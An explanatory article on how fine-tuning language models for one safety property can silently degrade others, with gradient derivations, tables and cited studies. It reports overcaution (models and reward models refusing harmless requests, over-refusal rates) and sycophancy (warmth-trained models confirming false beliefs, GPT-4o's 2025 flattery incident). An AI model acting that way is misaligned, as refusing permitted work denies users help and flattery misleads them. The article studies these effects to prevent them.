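# How improving one safety property of a language model can silently worsen another during fine-tuning

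## The safety properties involved and what makes a regression silent

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further to change how it behaves. Developers use it to make a model refuse dangerous requests, answer accurately, avoid stereotypes or adopt a friendlier manner, and afterwards they usually check whether they got the change they wanted. The same training can shift behavior they meant to leave alone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound kinder. The kinder versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on a knowledge test. But they were more likely to confirm a false belief, for instance when a user who felt low suggested that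 the Earth is flat.

The target property of a training change is the safety property developers want it to improve. Every other safety property is a non-target property. A regression is a fall in any safety property from one version of a model to the next. It is silent if the developer's own tests do not show it or if an average hides it.

### Five properties and how evaluators score them

Much of the vocabulary comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They expected that these aims would sometimes conflict and that the best behavior would be a compromise.

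A harmless model declines to assist with dangerous acts, avoids giving offense and takes care with sensitive advice. Evaluators send it harmful requests and count the safe responses, though they differ on what counts as safe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Sonnet 5 reports the share of responses that did not facilitate the harm, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *From Defender to Devil*, count only explicit refusals, so a response that steers the user somewhere safe without refusing counts as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that earlier models handled badly, so its scores can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often they fail in ordinary use. In a separate test for toxic language, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust*, had each model continue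 a prompt five times, scored the results with an automatic detector and kept the worst score.

A helpful model makes a real attempt at the task, answers concisely, and asks the user for missing information. Helpfulness is hard to score against an answer key, so evaluators often compare responses. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to choose between two models' responses and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Over-refusal, which is refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, involves both helpfulness and harmlessness. Evaluators usually test for it with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 5's over-refusal rate at 0.59%, or 1.54% with the system prompt from its chat product.

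An honest model gives accurate information, expresses as much confidence as its accuracy warrants, and is candid about its abilities. Most tests measure only accuracy. Li and colleagues used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions across 38 categories. OpenAI takes conversations in which users flagged a factual error and checks whether the new model repeats the error or makes others.

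Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, so it involves both honesty and emotional tone. To measure it, testers add a wrong belief to a question with a known answer and see how far the model's accuracy drops. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, made the model excessively sycophantic, as *SpecEval* (2025) recounts.

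Askell and colleagues classified discrimination under harmlessness, but bias deserves its own score because a model can refuse every request for bomb instructions and still endorse a stereotype. Li and colleagues showed their models 1,152 stereotyped statements, covering 24 demographic groups and 16 topics in three wordings each, and counted how often the models agreed. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) includes questions about people in a short text that doesn't contain the answer, so a model that names one of them is relying on an assumption.

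Emotional tone is how a response sounds, as distinct from what it says. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. They scored it with an automatic metric that separates the language of friends and mentors from that of strangers and examiners, then checked with human raters. Tone can be too agreeable or too negative. Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, but Anthropic also found slightly more of what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which discourage, dismiss or moralize.

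### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. The developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those responses more probable.

Preference training starts from judgments of which of two responses is better. Each example holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the older form, which Li and colleagues set out step by step, the developer first trains a reward model, a model that gives every response a score $r(x,y)$. Training fits the scores so that the probability of a person preferring $y_w$ is

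$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then lets the language model write responses of its own and pushes it toward those with a high value of

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability before this stage began. The subtracted term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from where it started, and $\beta$ sets how quickly it grows. The penalty applies only to prompts that come up in training, and it limits how far the model moves regardless of which property the move worsens.

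Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. It minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

which shrinks as the preferred response gains probability, relative to the starting model, over the rejected one. With either method the model learns whatever the judges happened to favor. If they tend to like agreeable answers, agreeableness rises along with the quality they had in mind.

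Developers can combine any of these methods with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which determines which weights change. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix $W$, trains two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, and uses $W+BA$ in place of $W$. It trains few parameters but can still change a model's behavior substantially. LoRA is common in research on side effects because it makes fine-tuning require fewer computing resources. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) used it for all four of their open-weight models in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of the warmth study.

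### A table of effects

Side effects are easiest to follow in a table with training changes as rows and properties as columns. Each cell holds the score after training minus the score before. Meng and colleagues write the same idea as a vector. They describe a model $M$ by nine risk scores, $R(M)$, and the effect of a defense $d$ is

$$\Delta R = R(M_d)-R(M),$$

where $M_d$ is the model after the defense. They run each test five times on each version and apply a t-test, a standard check of whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. A significant rise in a non-target risk counts as a conflict, a significant fall as a synergy, and anything else as neutral.

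Three rows illustrate such a table. The warmth row comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, the row on general preference data from Li and colleagues, and the fairness row from one Mistral model that Meng and colleagues tested.

| Training change | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Honesty | Freedom from bias | Emotional tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning for warmth | refusals of harmful requests: about 0 | not measured | wrong answers: +7.4 points | not measured | warmer (target) |
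| PPO or DPO on general preference data | toxicity: about 0 | not measured | correct answers: −25% | agreement with stereotypes: +150% | not measured |
| DPO for fairer answers | harmful requests not refused: +8.6% | over-refusal: +10.4% | not measured | target | not measured |

Every row has two blanks, which do not mean zero. The warmth figure is in percentage points, while the other rows give changes relative to the starting score, so a rise from 1% to 2% looks the same in those rows as a rise from 40% to 80%. On tests that count failures, a plus sign means the model got worse.

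### Conflict, spillover and general damage

Negative transfer is the general term for training on one objective that makes performance on another worse. It covers three situations with different causes.

Two properties sometimes conflict on the same prompt. If a user asks for help with a robbery, the most helpful response is also the most harmful. Bai and colleagues measured this conflict with reward models. A model trained only on judgments of helpfulness ranked pairs from the harmlessness data correctly much less than half the time, and a model trained only on judgments of harmlessness also scored well below half on the helpfulness data. A model that had learned nothing about the other property would have scored about half, so these models had learned to prefer the wrong response.

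But some of that conflict came from how the team gathered its data. In the harmlessness task, crowdworkers picked the more harmful response, so the data showed what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Flat refusals scored very well and were easy to learn. Model size also mattered. When the team raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

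Later evidence also leaves the size of the conflict open. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated across all the training configurations, even though some of the training aimed at both. However, the experiments used only DPO and a single benchmark. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer legitimate ones. The Pareto front is the set of models for which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A better model can still move beyond today's front, even if objectives conflict along it.

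Spillover is stranger because it appears on prompts where the two properties don't conflict. Meng and colleagues measured a 71% rise in how often the fairness-trained Mistral model in the table completed a prompt with a real person's email address from its training data, though treating men and women alike doesn't require revealing anyone's address. Li and colleagues conjecture that stereotyping rose after general preference training because training on judgments of helpfulness teaches a model to agree with users, and their bias test asks the model whether it agrees. A test with a different format might show a smaller effect.

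General damage depends little on the content of the training. Almost any fine-tuning can reduce a model's knowledge or fluency, and its scores for honesty or helpfulness then fall too. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), fine-tuning on two ordinary question-answering datasets made models less coherent. SafeLoRA, a variant of LoRA used to preserve safety, made the Llama models safer but consistently less accurate, and it made one Qwen model both less safe and less accurate. Small models seem more vulnerable. Bai and colleagues found that preference training hurt their small models on a broad range of language tests, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters held steady or improved.

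A control run can separate general damage from conflict and spillover. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of their models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style. The changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so general damage from fine-tuning is a poor explanation for the warm models' mistakes. Examining the prompts on which the score fell can distinguish conflict from spillover without extra training.

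### Four ways a regression stays silent

The simplest reason a regression goes unnoticed is that nobody measured the property. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it created new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. The team could compare the new version with the one from August, but earlier releases had gone out before those test sets existed. A regression can also go unnoticed because the test fails to detect it. Bai and colleagues used a simplified form of the bias benchmark BBQ, on which even language models with no safety training looked unbiased. They attributed this result to the measurement and drew no conclusions from it.

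Test conditions can also hide a regression. Claude Sonnet 5's rate of harmless responses was 1.06 points lower than its predecessor's without a system prompt, but 0.91 points higher with the chat product's system prompt. A developer who tested only with that prompt would have recorded a gain and missed the decline.

Averaging hides a regression more subtly, since the evidence is in the developer's own data. Anthropic traced that one-point fall mainly to conversations about illegal substances, in which the model's harm-reduction advice sometimes included specific doses. If the 16 policy areas carried equal weight and one accounted for the whole fall, the rate in that area would have dropped by 17 points. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, also released in June 2026, Anthropic found performance similar to earlier models overall but some regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm.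 In both cases, Anthropic examined the results behind the average and published what it found.

Effects can cancel across training stages as well as across topics. In Li and colleagues' models, toxicity rose slightly during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during preference training, ending about where it started. They attribute the rise to the models imitating preferred responses, some of which contained toxic text. They attribute the fall to preference training steering the models away from the rejected responses, which were more toxic. A developer who reused only the supervised stage would get the rise without the later fall.

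A regression can also be too small to distinguish from noise in the test. On long child-safety conversations without a system prompt, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 5 at 88% and its predecessor at 92%, each plus or minus 3 points, and treated the gap as within the margin of error. OpenAI noted that GPT-6 Astra's decline on hateful image prompts was not statistically significant. These judgments are reasonable for a single release, but three consecutive drops of 3 or 4 points would add up to about 10 points, and each could still be statistically insignificant compared with the previous version.

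Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a regression. Meng and colleagues labeled a 0.95% rise in one model's errors at recognizing bias as a conflict because five runs gave nearly the same result. They labeled a 32% rise in another model's answers to intrusive privacy questions as neutral because the runs varied.

The most misleading tests measure a proxy that moves in the opposite direction from the property it stands for. A natural test of privacy is to ask a model directly for private information, and safety training teaches models to refuse questions that sound like that. Meng and colleagues studied one such defense, a method that erases hazardous knowledge, on the model Zephyr. They found that compliance with direct requests for private information fell by 37%, while leaks of real email addresses in response to innocuous half-finished sentences rose by 27%.

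## Theory and experiments on optimizing several objectives together

In 2022, Bai and colleagues trained one assistant to be both helpful and harmless, updating the assistant and its reward models about once a week with new human judgments. They found that this training was fully compatible with specialized skills such as programming and summarization, but that helpfulness and harmlessness were less compatible with each other. Researchers have since studied why improving one objective worsens another, and whether it has to. Part of the reason is how a single training step is calculated.

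### The effect of one training step

A training step lowers a loss, a number that is high when a model does badly on an objective. Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, and let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be its losses on objectives A and B. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, that points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Write $g_A$ and $g_B$ for the two gradients. Training on A moves the weights a short way against $g_A$:

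$$\theta'=\theta-\eta\,g_A,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function from its slope and curvature at one point, gives the effect on B:

$$L_B(\theta')-L_B(\theta)\approx-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_A^{\top}H_B\,g_A.$$

The dot product $g_A\cdot g_B$ multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds the results. It is positive when the angle between the gradients is less than 90 degrees and negative when it is more. The matrix $H_B$ describes the curvature of B's loss, or how fast its slope changes as the weights move. When the step size $\eta$ is small, the dot product usually dominates because the curvature term shrinks with the square of $\eta$.

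Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients of the two losses are $g_A=(1,0)$ and $g_B=(-0.6,0.8)$, so their dot product is $-0.6$. A gradient step on A's loss with a step size of 0.1 lowers that loss by about 0.1 and raises B's loss by about 0.06. If B's loss has a curvature of 1 along the step, the second-order term adds another 0.005 to B's loss. A developer who tracked only A would see only the improvement.

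The curvature term matters most when B's loss is at a minimum. There, $g_B$ is zero, so the dot product vanishes. The curvature cannot be negative, since otherwise a nearby point would have a lower loss. Small steps for A can therefore leave B unchanged or harm it, but they can't improve it. The harm starts small. With a curvature of 1, one step of length 0.1 raises B's loss by 0.005, while ten such steps in the same direction raise it by 0.5, a hundred times as much. A model that has just finished thorough refusal training may be roughly at such a minimum, in which case a check early in the next round of fine-tuning would detect almost no harm.

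The same reasoning explains why Bai and colleagues found that, during reinforcement learning, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the model's KL divergence from its starting point. KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted, and it is the average of the quantity that the PPO penalty subtracts. It is zero at the start and can't go below zero, so it grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved. Reward is not yet at its peak, so it grows in proportion to the distance. Doubling the gain in reward therefore takes about four times the KL divergence.

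Real training is more complicated than this. A language model has billions of weights, optimizers rescale the gradient before they apply it, and every batch of examples gives a slightly different gradient. A loss is also only a proxy for a safety property, so a lower loss on a set of refusal examples doesn't guarantee safer behavior on other prompts.

### Projecting out the conflict

If a step for A harms B, the developer can remove the harmful part before taking it. Gradient projection, a technique from multi-task learning, subtracts from $g_A$ whatever lies along $g_B$:

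$$g_A'=g_A-\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\,g_B.$$

In the example, $g_B$ has length 1, so the result is $(1,0)+0.6\times(-0.6,0.8)=(0.64,0.48)$. Its dot product with $g_B$ is $-0.384+0.384=0$. To first order (ignoring curvature), the new step leaves B's loss unchanged and lowers A's loss by 0.064 instead of 0.1.

So protecting B reduces the progress on A by 36%. The reduction depends on the angle between the gradients. If the dot product were $-0.9$, with both gradients still of length 1, the reduction would be 81%, and if the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, projection would remove the entire step. Projection also fails when B is most exposed, at its minimum. There $g_B$ is zero, so there is nothing to project out, and the curvature term still makes B worse.

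### Weighted sums and the Pareto front

A simpler and more common approach is to combine the losses into one, with a weight for each objective. If the developer puts 80% of the weight on A and 20% on B, the combined gradient is $0.8\,g_A+0.2\,g_B=(0.68,0.16)$. A step of size 0.1 against it lowers A's loss by 0.068 and raises B's by 0.028. The weighted sum still falls by about 0.049, so a developer who tracks only that sum sees an improvement and misses the harm to B. With these gradients, B's loss rises whenever A has more than 62.5% of the weight.

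Averages over users can hide a loss in the same way. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, consider a model that must serve people who want different balances of objectives. They compare two policies, where the first does better than the second for most preferences and worse by the same amount for a minority. If the minority makes up 10%, the first policy's average is still higher by 80% of that amount, so training on the average will favor it at the minority's expense.

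Deciding whether B had to get worse requires some definitions. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard ones. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model is Pareto optimal, and so lies on the Pareto front, if no available model dominates it. A model is Pareto critical if no small change to its weights improves every objective at once. With two objectives, this means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

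The model in the example isn't Pareto critical, because a step with equal weights lowers both losses by 0.02. Its gradients are about 127 degrees apart, so their dot product is negative, but this shows only that a step taken for A alone will harm B.

Chen and colleagues built a training method around that gap. It searches a small region around the weighted gradient for the direction that maximizes the smallest gain across the objectives. A constant $c$ sets the size of the region. With $c=0.4$, their setting for two of the models, the 80/20 step in the example becomes roughly $(0.51,0.38)$. A's loss falls by 0.051 instead of 0.068, and B's hardly changes. In large models the correction sometimes gave too much weight to the low-priority objective, so the team capped each objective's share of the correction at the weight the developer had chosen.

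They tested the method on about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In 60% of the pairs the better summary was also the longer one, so training for quality worked against training for brevity. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 80% of the weight on quality, all three methods improved quality, but only the conflict-averse one also improved brevity. To test safety, they trained four Qwen and Gemma models on pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-5.1 judge the responses with priority on harmlessness. When helpfulness had 80% of the weight, the method won between 53% and 77% of comparisons with each of the other methods. It did less well when harmlessness had most of the weight, and lost more often than it won against some methods that were slightly more harmless but much less helpful.

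Their proof shows that training converges to a Pareto-critical point, which doesn't guarantee that every objective ends up better than it began.

The front is defined by the available models, so it depends on which models are included and how they are scored. Lee and colleagues point out that weighted sums can also miss part of it, because no choice of weights leads to a region where the front bends inward. In their experiments, they trained a single LLaMA-2 model that takes the desired balance from its prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." They focused training on the balances where the model did worst. On a standard measure of how much of the score space a front covers, their model scored 10.6 for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 9.5 for the best rival tested. Both used the same base model and reward models. The curves in such studies therefore show what a particular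 method achieved, and a better method can move them outward.

### Reward models that learn two objectives

The conflict can start in the reward model that scores the language model's responses, before fine-tuning of the language model begins. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 small reward models on the data that Bai and colleagues collected. They trained three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2 on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data or both, using three random seeds for each combination. A reward model passes a test item if it scores the better response above the worse ones. The table gives average accuracy on five of the 25 tests.

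| Test | Harmlessness data only | Helpfulness data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Answering harmless requests that sound harmful | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Answering ordinary instructions (harder AlpacaEval set) | 15.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| Rejecting answers that only look helpful (hand-written set) | 65.5% | 20.7% | 20.9% |

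On average, the models trained on both kinds of data scored about one point lower on the 17 helpfulness tests than the models trained on helpfulness alone, but about 10 points lower on the eight harmlessness tests than the models trained on harmlessness alone. A developer who tested the mixed models only for helpfulness would have missed the larger drop in harmlessness. Unequal amounts of the two kinds of data could also produce such a gap.

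Contrary to the usual account, the last row of the table shows that harmlessness training improved performance on tests where the worse answer looks attractive, while helpfulness training reduced it, even though these tests count as measures of helpfulness. The two kinds of training can therefore conflict on some tests and complement each other on others.

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked at how the mixed model did on the items that at least one specialist got right. It got 57% of them right for helpfulness and 62% for harmlessness. These figures are less bad than they sound, because the specialists often gave opposite answers. On some tests, one or the other was therefore right on nearly every item, so the measure is close to the mixed model's plain accuracy.

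Their more distinctive evidence comes from inside the models. They marked the 10% of neurons that were most active on each kind of data and compared the sets from the two specialists. About 50% of all marked neurons appeared in both sets, against 30% for neurons drawn at random. When they switched off the shared neurons in a mixed model, accuracy fell by 10 points on harmlessness tests and by 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons that belonged to only one set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. At 50% overlap, the shared group is only about twice as large as either of the others, which is too small a difference to explain the gap in accuracy loss.

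Both objectives might need what the shared neurons compute. To test this, the researchers copied the activity of those neurons from each specialist into the mixed model and recorded whether the two copies moved accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). On harmlessness tests the average was −0.5, compared with +0.375 for random neurons, so the copies tended to have opposite effects. On helpfulness tests it was −0.04, compared with +0.09, which is little sign of conflict. The evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons therefore comes mainly from the harmlessness tests. It is also limited to small scoring models, where Bai and colleagues had found the conflict to be sharpest, and chat models may use their neurons differently.

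Lee and colleagues measured the disagreement more directly. They took responses from a LLaMA-2 model that they had not yet trained for either objective, scored them with one reward model for harmlessness and another for helpfulness, and counted how often the two ranked a pair of responses in the same order. The two reward models agreed on 26% of pairs, whereas unrelated scorers would agree on half. The rate was the same on Bai and colleagues' prompts and on BeaverTails, a set of prompts about harmful subjects. Scorers for helpfulness and humor agreed on 36% to 38% of pairs, and scorers for the quality and faithfulness of summaries agreed on 44%. In a variant of the summary task with a different quality scorer, their training method produced nearly the same responses whatever balance the prompt requested.

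With 26% agreement, a change that raises one scorer's score will usually lower the other's. Part of the disagreement comes from a fault in the harmlessness model, which gave high scores to refusals to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. A second harmlessness model, which the team had kept out of training, gave the same refusals low scores. The faulty model was trained on Bai and colleagues' data, in which flat refusals were rated very highly. This fault can't explain all of the disagreement, because agreement was just as low on BeaverTails, where refusing is often correct.

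### Changing the prompts and the labels

If training data causes some of the conflict, better data should reduce it. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflict to the prompts. They first measured it in a Llama 3 model. The harmless rate in the table is the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely. The helpful win rate is measured on ordinary instructions, on a scale where the starting model scores 50%.

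| Training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| DPO on each in turn, 64 samples per prompt | 97.5% | 46.4% |
| DPO on both together, 64 samples per prompt | 99.4% | 54.3% |

Training for either property alone harmed the other by 14 to 17 points. For the last two rows, the researchers had the model write 64 responses to each prompt and built preference pairs from the best and worst. Training on the objectives one after the other left helpfulness below where it started, while training on them together improved both properties. This comparison deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because a developer who adjusts a finished model is usually training on one objective after another.

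Huang and colleagues investigated why increasing the number of responses per prompt from 16 to 64 hardly changed the results of joint training. More than 30% of the responses to purely safety-related prompts had the lowest possible helpfulness score, and sampling more didn't produce better ones. They concluded that a prompt with a single purpose limits the rewards that any response to it can earn.

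Their remedy, MORA, rewrites prompts on which the model's responses score poorly on one objective. A language model merges each of these prompts with a question that calls for the missing quality. For example, a request for a poison recipe might become one that also asks how hospitals treat the poisoning. The model being trained then answers several versions of each merged prompt many times. MORA keeps the version with the widest gap between its best acceptable response and its worst unacceptable one, and uses those two responses as a DPO pair.

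About 5,900 of these examples replaced the safety-only data. In one experiment with three objectives in turn, the Llama model reached 99.7% on harmlessness, 76.6% on helpfulness and 72.5% on truthfulness, compared with 87.3%, 71.6% and 66.6% for the best competing method. With another dataset, however, plain DPO on general preference data was slightly more helpful than MORA, at 72.9% against 72.5%, though it handled only 52% of harmful requests safely.

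These are large improvements, but they don't show that the original conflict is gone. A merged prompt contains something the model can safely help with, but the bare request for a recipe still doesn't. The evaluation also tested harmlessness on harmful requests and helpfulness on general instructions, and neither test is designed to catch over-refusal.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which response pairs to label, and for which objective, when each label costs money. Every method in the comparison used 1,800 labels and the same training procedure, including Chen and colleagues' conflict-averse step, so only the choice of labels differed. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and the objectives of helpfulness and harmlessness, two established selection methods improved harmlessness but worsened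 helpfulness, while the paper's own method improved both.

The methods that performed worse all used the gradient correction, so the correction alone was not enough. A training step can only balance the objectives according to the examples it receives, and poorly chosen examples misrepresent what one of the objectives requires.

Vu and colleagues also tested the popular shortcut of discarding every pair on which the objectives disagree. It lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They argue that a model can't match both labels on such a pair, so at least one always provides a training signal. On a pair where the objectives agree, training stops having any effect once the model has learned the shared answer. Reward models supplied the labels and most of the scores, so the result may not carry over to human judgments.

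### Redefining the target

OpenAI went further and changed what counts as success. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) start from a weakness in refusal training, which teaches a model to either answer or refuse each request. They asked OpenAI's o3, which had this training, for the current, wire length and circuit resistance needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 gave full specifications when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when they asked for the same information in more suspicious wording.

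Safe-completion training scores the response instead of sorting the request. One reward model gives it a safety score $s$ between 0 and 1, with lower scores for more serious violations. Another gives it a helpfulness score $h$ between 0 and 1. The reward is the product:

$$r=h\cdot s.$$

Multiplying the helpfulness score $h$ by the safety score $s$ gives zero reward to a response that fails completely on either objective, while a weighted sum can still reward it. With equal weights, the sum gives 0.5 to both a dangerous but perfectly helpful answer ($h=1$, $s=0$) and a safe but useless refusal ($h=0$, $s=1$). The product also scales the reward for extra helpfulness by $s$, so extra helpfulness adds nothing to the reward when $s=0$ and counts fully when $s=1$.

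The definition of helpfulness also changed, so that a response can earn a high $h$ either by doing what the user asked or by declining with an explanation and offering useful alternatives. OpenAI rewrote the underlying policy on illicit behavior as well. The earlier version ruled out requests that sought advice on wrongdoing or came too close to it. The new version rules out responses that would make harm materially easier, so the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves operate but not a working procedure.

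Yuan and colleagues tested the idea on two models that had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other fine-tuning data, but different safety-training targets. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, four times each. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. It was also more helpful, and its remaining failures were less severe. This is good evidence that the choice of target had been causing some of the conflict. The helpfulness comparison is slightly less controlled because it covers only responses that the grader judged safe, which may be to different prompts for each model.

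The improvement still leaves some users worse off. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, withheld the currents and resistances for the pyrotechnic charge and offered safety standards, a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. A licensed technician with an honest reason to ask got less direct help than o3 had given. The new scoring counts GPT-5's response as helpful, though the technician might disagree.

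### How much of the trade-off is inherent

An inherent trade-off is most plausible when the request itself is harmful. Under OpenAI's revised policy, a model should still refuse when someone announces a plan to blow up a building. A milder trade-off also arises when a request's purpose is unclear, because the model can't verify who is asking.

Those cases don't explain most of what the experiments measured. Huang and colleagues tested helpfulness and harmlessness on different prompts, so the definitions allow a model to score 100% on both. When safety training makes a model worse at following ordinary instructions, the decline reflects what the model learned from its data. The improvement from training on both objectives together supports this explanation, as do Vu and colleagues' results, in which only the selection of labels changed.

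Much of the evidence for a deep conflict, including the 26% agreement between reward models, also consists of disagreements about which of two responses is better. If one response is a dangerous recipe and the other a curt refusal, the refusal will always score higher on safety and the recipe higher on helpfulness. But a third response may be safer than the recipe and more helpful than the refusal, so the disagreement doesn't show that the prompt forces a choice between the two objectives. Safe-completion training rewards that third response. Huang and colleagues drew more samples to look for better responses and didn't find them, but they sampled from one model that had not learned to write them and used a narrower idea of helpfulness.

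The training data and method seem to account for most of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness in these experiments, but a smaller part would remain under any training. The size of that part depends on how often real users send requests with no good alternative to complying or refusing, which none of these studies estimates.

Reducing the conflict between two objectives also does little for the others. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the faster GPT-5 model handled requests for illicit advice significantly better than GPT-4o, and attributes the gain to safe-completions. In the same tests, the GPT-5 model did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content failures to be low severity. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute those declines to safe-completions.

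## Experiments that target one property and measure the others

A developer who measures only helpfulness and harmlessness won't see what training does to privacy or stereotyping. Li and colleagues measured such side effects of ordinary preference training in 2024. Meng and colleagues have since measured them in 32 models that researchers had modified to reduce a particular risk.

### Five properties before and after preference training

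Li and colleagues used three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and the original 7-billion-parameter Llama. These models are small and old, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but few later studies have such a clean design. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train each model on the preferred responses from about 100,000 of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO. They tested the models before and after each stage, so they could attribute each change to a stage.

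| Property | Average change | Stage with most of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to recognize immoral acts | −31% | both stages contributed |
| Agreement with stereotypes | +150% | supervised fine-tuning |
| Correct answers on TruthfulQA | −25% | supervised fine-tuning |
| Leaks of private information | +12% | PPO or DPO |
| Toxicity | about 0 | a slight rise, then a fall |

The largest side effects appeared during supervised fine-tuning, before any model was trained on preference comparisons. The small rise and fall in toxicity is consistent with the training data, in which 5.7% of the preferred responses were highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones.

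Privacy worsened mainly in the second stage. In the test, a system prompt says that certain information, such as phone numbers, is private. The user then lists several people's numbers and asks for one of them. Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that comparisons rewarded the models for complying with the latest request. But the user in this test already has the number, so the score mostly measures which of two conflicting instructions the model follows.

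The drop in truthfulness is also hard to interpret. The figure is relative, so it could describe a fall from 28% to 21%, and 21% is about what guessing among four or five options would score. The test also requires the model to repeat the correct option. In the paper's sample response, the model gives the number of one option with the wording of another. Small models can lose marks this way without becoming less truthful.

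### The effect of saying yes more often

In the stereotype test, "yes" answers count as bias. Each question in the morality test describes an act, and the model must judge whether it is morally wrong. All 983 acts are wrong, so the error rate is the share of "no" answers. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore get the worst possible score for bias and a perfect score for moral judgment.

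Suppose that a model gets a share $k$ of the questions in each test right because of their content, and on the rest says yes with probability $y$. Its two scores are then

$$\text{bias}=(1-k)\,y,\qquad \text{moral errors}=(1-k)(1-y).$$

If fine-tuning raises $y$ and leaves $k$ unchanged, bias goes up and moral errors go down by the same number of points. This could produce both the study's worst result and its only clear improvement.

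In the published figures, agreement with stereotypes rose by more than 40 points, from below 40% to above 80%. Moral errors fell by 16 to 19 points, from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. As a rough estimate, an equal drift toward "yes" on both tests could explain all of the improvement in moral judgment but less than half of the rise in bias. The rest may come from a stronger pull toward "yes" on statements than on questions, or from real stereotyping. Li and colleagues' explanation, that training on helpfulness makes models agree with users, fits the stereotype test better than the morality test, in which the user expresses no opinion.

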